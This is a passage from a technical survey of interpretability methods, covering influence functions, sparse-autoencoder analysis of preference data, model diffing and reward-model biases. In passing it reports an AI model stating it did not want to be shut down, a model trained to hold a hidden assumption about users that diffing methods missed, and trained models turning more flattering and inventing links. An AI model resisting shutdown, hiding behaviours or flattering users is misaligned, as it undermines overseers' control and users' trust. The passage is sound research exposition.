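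These experiments all used image classifiers. Tests of language-model features usually rely on fixed mixtures of examples instead. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a study of a variant of sparse autoencoders, checks each description on 10 top tokens and 15 random ones. An early version of EleutherAI's detection test used texts from across the range of activation strengths and 20 random texts that didn't activate the feature.

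Such small random sets can easily miss that an explanation is too broad. The introduction's example explanation, which had about 1% precision, wrongly fitted 1% of the silent texts. A random sample of 20 silent texts would include none of these wrong matches 82% of the time, and a sample of 100 would include none 37% of the time. Reweighting the results from such a sample wouldn't help, because there would be no wrong matches to reweight.

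Importance sampling should be useful here. A small text model could replace SigLIP and select texts that seem to fit the explanation, whether or not the feature fires on them. The language model that judges the texts would also make mistakes. Repeated judgments could be pooled in the same way if its errors were reasonably independent, but that is doubtful when one model judges the same text several times.

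*Beyond Top Activations* also tests a version that needs no guide model and samples images in proportion to their squared standardized activation. This version was clearly better than uniform sampling but not as good as the version with SigLIP. For a sparse language feature, it would mostly sample texts on which the feature fires, so it would do little to measure precision.

Sampling by activation would at least find examples of rare features. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) attributes 18% of a sample of failed explanations to features that fire less than 0.001% of the time. A uniform sample of 10,000 inputs would miss such a feature at least 90% of the time. Even with sampling by activation, the corpus may contain too few examples of some of these features to support any description.

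## Training examples ranked by influence

In training-data attribution, researchers rank a model's training examples by their influence on one of its answers. The examples in earlier sections were instead inputs to a model that had already been trained.

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, train the model again and see how the model's answer changes. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate these effects from the model already trained. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and in 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang used them to explain the predictions of modern machine-learning models.

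### The formula

The influence of training example i on a test input t is

I(t, i) = gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

- gᵢ is the gradient of the training example's loss. It has one number per model parameter, which measures how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly.
- H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns the example's pull on the parameters into the distance they would actually move, which is large where the loss is flat and small where it is steep.
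- gₜ is the gradient of the test input's loss. It turns the movement of the parameters into a change in that loss.

If the influence is positive, giving the example more weight lowers the test loss, and removing it from a training set of n examples raises the test loss by roughly I(t, i)/n. The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single, bowl-shaped minimum. Neural networks don't meet this assumption, so the formula is only an approximation for them.

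The gradient gᵢ tends to be large when the model fits the example badly. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient for logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier. The gradient's length is (1 − p)‖x‖ and the loss is −log p, where x is the input and p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The factor 1 − p is 0.01 for an example with p = 0.99 and 0.9 for a mislabelled one with p = 0.1, 90 times as large.

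The formula includes gᵢ for every test input, so the mislabelled example always has this 90-fold advantage. It can easily rank first for many test inputs that have little in common with it or with each other.

### Dividing by the overall effect

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, proposed a correction. They ask which training example would change the test loss most if every example could change the model only by the same small amount. The answer is the example with the largest *relative influence*,

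I(t, i) / ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖,

where the denominator is the length of the parameter shift that the example causes. A second version divides by √I(i, i), the square root of the example's influence on its own loss. This limits the change in the model's losses instead of the change in its parameters.

In logistic regression, the factor 1 − p appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the first version, so it cancels. More generally, relative influence depends on the direction of the parameter shift, not its length.

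Suppose a model has two parameters, and compare an outlier with a typical example:

| | Outlier | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter shift H⁻¹gᵢ | (5, 12) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Length of the shift | 13 | 1 |
| Influence on a test input with gradient (1, 0) | 5 | 0.8 |
| Relative influence on that input | 5/13 ≈ 0.38 | 0.8 |
| Influence on a test input with gradient (0, 1) | 12 | 0.6 |
| Relative influence on that input | 12/13 ≈ 0.92 | 0.6 |

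Ordinary influence ranks the outlier first for both test inputs. Relative influence ranks the typical example first for the input with gradient (1, 0), but it still ranks the outlier first for the other input, because most of the outlier's effect lies in the direction of that input's gradient. So relative influence doesn't exclude outliers altogether.

Barshan and colleagues tested it on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. They listed the most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images, then counted how many different images appeared across the lists. The table also gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to the correct labels of those images.

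| Method | Distinct images ranked first | Average probability | Distinct images in the top five | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 2,279 | 0.431 | 4,869 | 0.511 |
| Relative influence (parameters) | 8,264 | 0.918 | 26,381 | 0.910 |
| Relative influence (losses) | 8,336 | 0.931 | 26,550 | 0.920 |

The top-five lists had 50,000 places in total, but only 4,869 different images appeared in them when images were ranked by ordinary influence. Many of these were hard for the classifier.

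Five random picks per test image would cover about 31,600 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so the larger number of distinct images doesn't by itself show that relative influence finds relevant ones. Individual cases give better evidence. One comes from a model that guesses the language of a surname. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", the training examples with the highest ordinary influence were Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Bakai" and "Jugai". The examples with the highest relative influence were names like "Gasyukov" and "Tsarakov".

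Barshan and colleagues also retrained a classifier of handwritten digits after removing the top-ranked training example for each of 100 test images. The test loss rose by 0.0106 on average with ordinary influence and by 0.0084 with the parameter version of relative influence, a difference within the margin of error. But removing the examples chosen by relative influence changed the parameters only about a tenth as much.

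### When an outlier is the right explanation

Relative influence measures something different from what influence functions were designed to measure. In the two-parameter example, removing the outlier would raise the loss on the first test input more than six times as much as removing the typical example, yet relative influence ranks the outlier second. Relative influence may be a good way to show a user something similar to their input, but it's a bad way to find out which training example the answer depended on most.

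Barshan and colleagues accept that someone debugging a model may want to see the outliers. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a 2025 review, uses I(i, i), an example's influence on itself, to find mislabelled digits. The second version of RelatIF divides by the square root of this quantity, so the correction weakens the signal that helps to find labelling errors.

*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) defines class outliers as training examples with high loss, which often look partly like another class. The paper compares relative influence with ordinary influence on photographs of dogs and fish. The top two training images selected by relative influence had an average similarity of 0.74 to the image being explained, compared with 0.50 for ordinary influence.

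To measure this drawback, the researchers trained a spam filter on text messages with added rules, such as "every French message is spam." If the filter has learned this rule, a good explanation of its decision about a French message should include other French messages, whether they follow the rule or break it. The rule's condition applied to 76% to 82% of the examples selected by ordinary influence, depending on how many the researchers selected, but to only 20% to 30% of those selected by relative influence.

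Nematov and colleagues explain that messages covered by a rule had high losses, especially the few that broke it, so relative influence ranked them lower. They add that the method favours examples with very low losses. That fits the CIFAR-10 result, where the selected images had an average probability above 0.9 although the classifier got only 73% of test images right. RelatIF may therefore favour easy examples, not just remove the preference for hard ones.

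The experiment used rules designed to make unusual examples important, so the drawback may be smaller on ordinary data. The similarity measure also gives higher scores to examples that look alike, whether or not the model relied on them.

### How much influence the top sequences carry

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used an approximation of H⁻¹ called EK-FAC and treated each 512-token stretch of training text as one example.

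For a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of training sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt and answer. Grosse and colleagues call this a very crude measure because it leaves out negative influence. If many weak influences are random and would largely cancel out, counting only the positive ones overstates the importance of weak sequences. Influence may therefore be more concentrated in the top sequences than these percentages indicate.

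Even so, the top 1% is far more than anyone reads. In a scan of 5 million sequences, it would be 50,000, while a published list might have ten. Each sequence also had little influence. An influence of 1 would mean that adding another copy of the sequence multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7, but values above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight cases the researchers plotted had a value above 1. They conclude that the model learned these answers from many sequences together.

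A list of the most influential training sequences can suggest what kind of text contributed to an answer, but it rarely identifies the source. In one case, an AI assistant said it didn't want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the conversation but had little to do with its subject. For the largest model, the top 20 included a story about the spaceship computer Hal and one about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

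The examples shown in the paper are not always the highest-ranked ones, because Grosse and colleagues usually skipped sequences whose influence came from very few tokens. These often looked irrelevant. If aⱼ is the influence of token j, the rule was to skip a sequence when

√(Σ aⱼ²) / Σ |aⱼ| > 2/3.

When k tokens share the influence equally, this ratio is 1/√k, so the rule removes a sequence when k is 1 or 2 and keeps it when k is 3. The researchers don't know whether the removed sequences reflect errors in the estimates or real influence. If the influence is real, the filter makes the lists look more meaningful than they are.

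### Confident tokens that almost disappear

Evidence for a fact can be concentrated in a few tokens of a document. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model couldn't have learned these facts anywhere else, so the researchers knew which documents had taught it each one. If N documents taught a fact, they counted how many of those documents were among the N ranked most influential.

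The results got worse when more documents taught the same fact. TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, found about 90% of the relevant documents when there was one per fact, but fewer than 10% when there were 50. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. A simple keyword search did well throughout because the invented functions had unique names. Yu and colleagues note that keyword search also beat gradient methods in some earlier benchmarks but not in others, such as *DATE-LM* (2025).

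The factor 1 − p again causes part of the problem. For each token, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model has learned a fact well, the token that states it has almost no gradient, so the document's score comes mostly from less predictable tokens elsewhere in the text. In one case, a document that had taught the model the relevant fact ranked 1,499th out of 1,500.

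Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The two gradients are related by

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p/(1 − p))),

so the new loss removes the factor. The document in the example above rose to 12th place. The researchers also tried scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens only. In one setting with misleading documents, a simple comparison of gradients found 1% of the right documents. It found 35% with the new loss, 30% with only the top ten tokens, and all of them with both changes.

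Dividing by the length of a whole document's gradient, much as RelatIF does, can't correct this imbalance because it rescales all the tokens equally. One method in the study compared only the directions of document gradients and still found fewer than 35% of the right documents in every setting.

To test the new loss on existing data, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, trained the model again and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. A larger drop means the ranking found documents that mattered more. With the largest number of documents removed, the drop grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes. Using only the top ten tokens changed the drop by at most six points here, probably because the evidence in these documents was less concentrated.

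### Checking a ranking by retraining

Removing the highest-ranked documents tests the top of a ranking. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), now a standard test, uses the influence estimates for all the training data:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. For each subset, add up the influence scores of its examples to predict how the model would respond to a test input if it had trained only on that subset.
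3. Train the model on each subset and record its actual response.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual responses, then average it over many test inputs.

Testing influence estimates by retraining the model typically takes hundreds or even thousands of training runs, according to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025). Grosse and colleagues couldn't retrain their models that often, so they compared their estimates with a simulated response in which the model stays close to its trained state. Agreement with this simulation shows that EK-FAC's approximation works, but not that the estimates match the effect of retraining without the example.

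Training is also partly random, because it depends on the starting values and the order of the data. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how much this lowers the measured score. If ρ is the correlation without random variation, R is the number of training runs averaged for each subset, and λ is the variance due to randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, the measured correlation is

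ρ / √(1 + λ/R).

For a typical test image in the CIFAR-10 experiment, λ was 3.43, so even perfect predictions would score only about 0.48 with one training run per subset and 0.77 with five. In an experiment with BERT, λ was only 0.19, and perfect predictions would score 0.98 with five runs. A lower score on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't mean that an attribution method works less well there.

The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves similarly. Vary and colleagues estimate λ from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. This let them reproduce the standard five-run score at the same accuracy with two to five times fewer runs.

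A method can have a high LDS and still put the wrong examples in its top five, because the score depends on predicting totals over random subsets that can each contain thousands of examples. The top-ranked examples are also the most likely to owe their rank to estimation error.

The test also assumes that the effects of training examples add up, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out. Suppose two documents each state one half of a fact, two others each state the other half, and the model needs both halves to answer a question. Four of the six possible pairs of documents contain both halves, and two don't. But all four documents are equally useful on average, so they get the same score, and adding the scores gives the same prediction for every pair.

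### Why the top examples are not the most influential group

Influence functions estimate the influence of a group of training examples on a test input by adding up its members' influences, as *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) explains. By that estimate, the most influential group of three always consists of the three most influential examples. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) describes several methods that choose groups in this way.

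A small regression shows how this can go wrong. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to five points: A at (1, 4), B and C both at (3, 3), and D and E both at (1, −2). The slope is Σxy/Σx² = 18/21, or about 0.86. The table shows how much the slope drops when we remove some of the points.

| Points removed | New slope | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| B (or C) | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| A and B | 0.45 | 0.40 |
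| B and C | 0.00 | 0.86 |

A has the largest effect of any single point, but the most influential pair is B and C. Each looks unimportant when removed alone because the other keeps the line from dropping much. Adding their separate effects predicts a drop of 0.21, a quarter of the actual drop when both are removed.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give a similar example in which the single most influential point isn't in the most influential set of three. Checking every possible set soon becomes impractical. They estimate that finding the most influential set of 10 points out of 100 this way would take about 200 days, even at a million sets per second.

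For a regression slope like this one, they found an exact shortcut. If rᵢ is the vertical distance from the fitted line to point i, removing a group S lowers the slope by

Σ xᵢrᵢ (over the points in S) / Σ xᵢ² (over the points that remain).

The algorithm gives every point a score of xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ², picks the highest-scoring points, sets η to the drop that removing them causes, and repeats until the choice stops changing. In the example, η starts at 0, so A scores 3.14, B and C score 1.29 each, and the algorithm picks A and either B or C. Removing them causes a drop of 0.40. With η = 0.40, A scores 3.55 and B and C score 4.91 each, so the algorithm switches to B and C, and its choice no longer changes.

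This shortcut doesn't work for neural networks in general, so researchers use approximations. Heo and colleagues add a term to the usual sum for each pair of examples, to account for overlap between the two examples' effects. For groups of similar examples, their estimates ranked the results of retraining more accurately than ordinary influence estimates did in all six combinations of dataset and model. An earlier correction, from *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019), was unstable in the same comparison.

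Heo and colleagues also used their method to choose training data for Llama 3.1 8B. They selected 5% of about 270,000 examples for each of seven tasks, trained the model on those examples and measured its performance.

| How they chose the examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.0 |
| Highest individual influence | 57.3 |
| Influence with the pairwise term | 66.9 |

Training on the examples with the highest individual influence gave worse results than training on a random selection. About two thirds of the gap came from one set of maths problems, on which the model scored 19%, compared with 47% for the random selection. Heo and colleagues attribute the poor results to redundancy, since highly influential examples tend to be alike. In smaller experiments with images, the top examples came from only a few classes.

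Comparing only the directions of gradients, as a method called LESS does, didn't reliably solve the problem. LESS averaged 61.2. It did very badly on one task and slightly better than random selection on the other six combined.

### Prototypes and criticisms

A researcher can show typical examples, together with some that the typical ones represent badly, instead of the most extreme examples. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) proposed this in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, calling the typical examples *prototypes* and the others *criticisms*.

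Their method, MMD-critic, needs a measure k(x, y) of how similar two items are. To choose m prototypes from n items, it looks for the set S that maximizes

F(S) = (2/(nm)) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1/m²) Σⱼ Σₗ k(xⱼ, xₗ),

where i runs over all the items, and j and l run over the prototypes. The first term rewards prototypes that are similar to the data as a whole, and the second penalizes prototypes that are similar to one another. Heo and colleagues' pairwise term discourages redundancy in much the same way. As DEEL's *MMDCritic* documentation explains, the software adds one prototype at a time, always choosing the one that raises F(S) most.

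To find criticisms, the method compares each item's average similarity to the data with its average similarity to the prototypes:

w(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, xⱼ).

It picks items where w(x) is far from zero, with an extra term that encourages variety. Suppose a collection has 48 photographs of spaniels, 47 of terriers and 5 of dogs in costumes, and similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between groups. The two best prototypes are a spaniel and a terrier. w is 0.48 − 0.5 = −0.02 for the spaniels, −0.03 for the terriers and 0.05 − 0 = 0.05 for the dogs in costumes, so the first criticism will be a dog in a costume. A random sample of three photographs would include one only about 14% of the time.

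Adding prototypes one at a time doesn't always produce the best set. Gao (2017), in slides about the paper, gives a condition that guarantees the result reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. But with 1,000 items, the condition requires the similarity between any two different items to be less than about a billionth of an item's similarity to itself. The method may still work well when this condition isn't met.

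MMD-critic describes a dataset but doesn't estimate what caused a model's answer. Someone could apply it to the few hundred sequences that most influenced an answer, to see which are typical and which are exceptions. The result would still depend on the influence estimates and the choice of similarity measure.

In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues found that the selected prototypes and criticisms helped people understand and reason about data. The researchers also classified new items by giving each one the label of its nearest prototype, and the results were competitive with those of other methods. This test supports only the choice of prototypes, because it doesn't use the criticisms.

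## Preference data described from the pairs that differ most

Developers train chatbots to write the kind of responses people prefer, using records of people's choices between two responses. A dataset can hold tens of thousands of these choices, and it's hard to know which qualities they reward.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find out what preference data contains without deciding in advance what to look for. They applied it to seven datasets, including votes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots.

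### From pairs of responses to 32 features

An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each pair, the researchers subtract the list for response B from the list for response A. They then train a small SAE on these differences. It has 32 features, about four of which are active on a typical pair. Additional features were mostly redundant.

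Unlike the SAE features discussed so far, these features can have negative values. A positive value means that response A shows the feature more, a negative value means that response B does, and zero means that the two responses don't differ on it. Which response counts as A is random.

GPT-5 names a feature by reading five pairs with large values and writing a short description of what sets response A apart. According to the paper's appendix, the five pairs are picked at random from the top 5% of the feature's values, which is a less extreme selection than taking the five largest. Suppose the two-concept feature from the introduction were a preference feature, with positive and negative values equally common. The five pairs with the largest values would all be about concept A, but about half of the pairs in the top 5% would be about concept B.

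The appendix doesn't specify whether the 5% is of all pairs or only of those on which the feature is active. If it is of all pairs, the selection is milder still. LMArena's feature for refusals is active on 16% of pairs, and presumably positive on about half of those, so the top 5% of all pairs would include more than 60% of the positive ones. Either way, the feature's value comes from the text, not the human vote, so selecting large values doesn't favour pairs with chance errors in the vote.

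A regression then estimates how each feature relates to people's choices:

Pr(the person prefers A) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. Movva and colleagues include ℓ because people often favour longer answers. They report the result as a change in *win rate*, which is how much more often response A is predicted to win when z is positive than when z is negative, at the same difference in length.

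In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. This is a correlation, and the emphasis on sustainability may not be why annotators preferred the other response. A simpler explanation may be that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request in these pairs, as in an answer to someone who wanted outfit ideas for a formal event.

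### Testing each description on ordinary pairs

Movva and colleagues test each description with a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, which labels 300 new pairs drawn at random from those on which the feature isn't zero. The label is +1 if the description fits response A better, −1 if it fits response B better, and 0 if it fits neither. The description's *fidelity* is the correlation between these labels and the feature's values. They keep the description if this correlation is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of features.

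This design uses extreme pairs to form a hypothesis and ordinary pairs to test it. A description that fits only the strongest pairs will get many zeros and a lower score. The test and the estimated change in win rate both use only pairs where the feature is nonzero.

Fidelity isn't tested on pairs where the feature is inactive, so it can't show how often the description fits those pairs. If a feature named "refuses" were inactive on half of all refusals, its fidelity could still be high. Checking this would require labels for a random sample of all pairs. Movva and colleagues collected such labels for a dozen descriptions, on 10,000 random pairs per dataset, to compare preferences between datasets. Comparing those labels with the features' values would provide much of the missing evidence.

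### How weak a passing description can be

With 32 features, the corrected threshold is 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. For 300 pairs, this corresponds to a t-statistic of about 3.19, so the smallest correlation that passes is

r = t / √(t² + 298) ≈ 0.18.

The square of 0.18 is about 0.03, so a description can pass if it accounts for about 3% of the variance in the feature's values.

To see what that means in practice, suppose the feature's value is always +1 or −1 when it is active. If the judge thinks the description applies to a share f of the pairs, and picks the right response in a share a of those, the correlation is

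r = √f · (2a − 1).

A description that applies to all 300 pairs would pass if the judge picked the right response about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A description that applies to only 10 pairs would also pass if it were right on all of them.

A narrow description passes even more easily when the pairs it fits have large values. In the two-concept feature, the description "about A" fits only 5% of the active pairs. If the judge is always right about those and answers "neither" for the rest, the fidelity is about 0.41. So passing a test on ordinary pairs doesn't guarantee that a description fits most of them, and how high the fidelity is also matters.

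The paper reports average fidelity but not the full distribution. The table compares the SAE with two simpler ways of getting 32 features from the same embeddings, with results averaged over the seven datasets. Principal components are the directions along which the differences between responses vary most.

| Source of the features | Average fidelity | Descriptions that passed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
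| SAE | 0.33 | 19.6 |
| Single embedding positions with the highest variance | 0.20 | 12.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 |

(The paper's complete lists are somewhat longer, with 160 passing descriptions for the seven datasets, or about 23 each.)

If the average of 0.33 covers all 32 features, the descriptions that passed must average at least 0.42, because those that failed scored below the threshold of 0.18. That is well above the threshold, but about the same as the score of "about A", which misses 95% of the active pairs. But even a perfect description would score below 1, because the judge's labels record only which response shows the feature more, not by how much. If the values followed a bell curve around zero, the highest possible score would be about 0.8.

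The scores are also slightly too high. The method generates five descriptions of each feature, each from a different draw of five pairs, keeps the one with the highest fidelity, and reuses that fidelity score in the significance test. For correlations around 0.33, picking the best of five equally good descriptions would inflate the score by up to about 0.06. It also raises the chance that at least one useless description in a dataset passes the test, from the intended 5% to about 12% if the scores are independent. Neither effect could explain why around 20 descriptions pass. Testing the selected description on 300 new pairs would remove both effects.

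Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short description rarely captures everything a feature responds to. They call the descriptions "only a starting point" and recommend looking at pairs across the range of a feature's values.

### Predicting choices and matching people's reasons

To check that the features capture something people care about, the researchers used them to predict people's choices. They compared the results with those of a *reward model*, a language model trained on human choices to score responses. They measured both by AUC, which here is the chance that a random pair in which the person chose A gets a higher predicted probability for A than a random pair in which the person chose B. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where guessing would give 0.5.

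| Dataset | SAE features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

A few features account for most of what is predictable in LMArena votes, but much less in HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic. These results are evidence that the features predict preferences, but not that their descriptions are accurate. The regression uses only the features' values, so its accuracy would be the same if every description were wrong.

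The descriptions can be tested against the reasons some annotators in Community Alignment wrote for preferring a response. For 5,000 random pairs, a language model judged whether any of the four active features matched the annotator's reason. At least one did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. If matches were independent, a single active feature would match about 21% of the time and an inactive one about 10%. The judge ignored direction, so praise for a list would match "uses narrative prose, not lists". The test shows that the descriptions often pick out the right topic, but many are general enough to match by accident.

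Three machine-learning researchers from outside the team also rated the descriptions of 47 features that predicted people's choices. By the median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The raters judged the wording of each description, not whether it fitted the feature.

Movva and colleagues also compared their method with an older one, Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model proposes principles from individual pairs that weren't selected for being extreme. They took the top ten features from each method in each of five datasets, or 50 per method. Of their own features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 from the older method. The older method's principles tended to be broader, and it missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe responses. But the two methods differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that starting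 from extreme pairs caused the better results.

### The vote against refusals

The strongest preference in the LMArena data is against a feature described as "refuses user's request", which lowers a response's win rate by 31 points. In the pairs with the largest values for this feature, one response typically refuses a toxic request and the other complies. Users nearly always chose the one that complied.

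The description fits the feature's other pairs less well. The feature is active on 16% of LMArena pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8% of all pairs, so at most 55% of the feature's active pairs can contain one. The rest may contain partial or evasive answers, which would still be related, but the 31 points measure the reaction to all the active pairs, not only to those with refusals.

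The researchers then tried to correct the data by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values of this feature. A reward model trained on the edited data had 46.2% accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test, up from 8.9%. Guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on other subjects didn't change significantly.

Using the most extreme pairs makes sense here because the description is most reliable for them, and swapping the labels of a pair that doesn't fit the description would damage the data. But because the experiment uses only these pairs, it provides no evidence that the description fits pairs with weaker values.

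Extreme pairs also helped show what individual people like. Community Alignment's annotators disagreed most about whether they preferred paragraphs or lists. A few conversations from an annotator predicted that person's other choices better when they were the ones with the largest values of this feature than when they were picked at random. Selecting pairs this way doesn't bias the estimated preference if the regression has the right form, because the selection depends on the responses and not on the person's choice.

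### Methods that test descriptions on strong examples

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied nearly the same method to the choices of three language models, which developers often use as cheap substitutes for human judges. They changed the selection in two ways, naming each feature from the five pairs with the largest values, out of 27,734, and testing the description on 100 further pairs that also had large values. The descriptions passed for 18 of 32 SAE features and 4 of 32 principal components.

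With fewer pairs, a correlation has to be higher to be significant, but the pairs are easier. In the two-concept example, "about A" could score almost perfectly, because a test restricted to strong pairs might contain nothing about B.

Wedgwood and colleagues describe each feature from the pairs that differ most, but they estimate the change in win rate from all pairs on which the feature is active. For instance, they found that all three models favoured responses about concrete structures and measurable processes over responses that embraced uncertainty, while people had the opposite preference. This difference between models and people may well be real, but the test doesn't show that the description fits most of the pairs used to estimate it. Their finding that the models favour refusals more than people do is better supported, since earlier work had found the same.

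In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) look for kinds of words that one language model predicts better than another. They train an SAE on a representation of each word in context, together with the probabilities that the two models give it. For each feature, they take the 50 words with the highest activations, drop those whose activations are far below the highest, and keep the feature only if the typical gap between the two models' probabilities is large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels the remaining words, then checks the label against examples from the same group.

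This check can catch a label that doesn't fit the words with the highest activations, but not one that fits only those words. These words may also have unusually large gaps between the two probabilities, because the probabilities help determine the activation. Tjuatja and Neubig relied mainly on reading the results, and they corrected or discarded some labels by hand.

### Comparing models on ordinary responses

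*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) selects extreme features instead of extreme examples. The method runs two collections of text through the same language model and finds the SAE features whose frequencies differ most. It labels each feature using ten random phrases that activate it and ten that don't, so the label doesn't depend on the strongest activations.

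Jiang and colleagues tested this on collections with known differences, such as films of different genres. The top features scored an average of 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone, where 1 means the same as the known difference and 0.5 means related. When they compared new models, a language model checked every response for each proposed difference. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in a prompt 20 percentage points more often than any of nine other models.

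Checking every response can show that a label is wrong. But if researchers found the difference in those same responses, the check can't show that it will appear on new prompts, and with more than 60,000 features, some will differ by chance. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, therefore looked for differences on 1,000 prompts and tested them on 500 others. They compared a version of Jiang's method with a simpler one, in which a language model describes the differences between each pair of responses and groups similar descriptions. The two methods did about equally well on new prompts.

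Kempf and colleagues also report separately how often a description applies and how often it then identifies the right model. One description, about unethical or harmful advice, was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the pairs. A description that applied to every pair and was right 51.7% of the time would have the same difference in frequency, 3.4 points. Fidelity combines the same two quantities, so reporting them separately would make it easier to tell a narrow description from an unreliable one.

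Neither method found that one of the models tended to assume the user is a woman, a behaviour researchers had deliberately trained into it. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the responses to these prompts. Testing the differences a method proposes can't reveal the ones it missed, unless researchers know in advance what it should find.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use ordinary examples rather than extreme ones. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses on one topic and proposes a difference between the two models being compared. Another language model then scores new responses by how well they fit the proposed difference, without being told which model wrote them. The researchers keep the proposed difference if the scores differ significantly between the two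 models, after correcting for the number of tests.

They tested the method by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one topic unrelated to the persona led to a correct description of it, and on average 65% of such topics did. But descriptions that missed the persona also passed, separating the two models on new text with an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for correct ones. The incorrect descriptions usually named a related but less specific trait.

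### Training a model to test the predictions

If a dataset rewards some quality, a model trained on it should show more of that quality. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues tested this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) using Dolci, a public preference dataset. They grouped related SAE features into clusters that represent broader concepts, and GPT-5 mini described the clusters from random examples.

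One version of their method groups pairs of responses by topic and measures whether a concept is more strongly associated with the chosen responses in one group than elsewhere. It keeps an effect only if the effect has the same sign in both halves of the data. This is a weak filter by itself, since noise would pass half the time. Goodfire's interactive viewer for such results labels each concept as typical of chosen or rejected responses, but bases the label only on prompts that strongly activate the concept.

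The stronger evidence comes from training. Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the chosen and rejected responses and compared what it wrote before and after training. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variance in how much the concepts changed. A second version, which starts from the prompts that most strongly express a topic, accounted for 58%. The researchers attribute the lower figure to many of these topics being rare, often making up about 0.1% of the data.

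Like the AUC in Movva's study, these percentages test the features, not their descriptions. But some descriptions led to correct predictions. Dolci appeared to reward compliance with unsafe requests, and after training, the model refused fewer harmful requests on standard tests. It also became more flattering in answers to speculative physics questions and added more links on sensitive topics, most of them invented. The researchers picked these cases because they were striking, so the cases don't show how often a description leads to a correct prediction.

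## Reward models explained by edited pairs

A reward model scores each response without explaining the score. One way to look for reasons is to read the pairs of responses whose scores differ most. But those responses usually differ in many ways at once, so it tends to be hardest to tell from these pairs which difference affected the scores.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence. They also found biases related to the order of the answers and the styles of particular language models.

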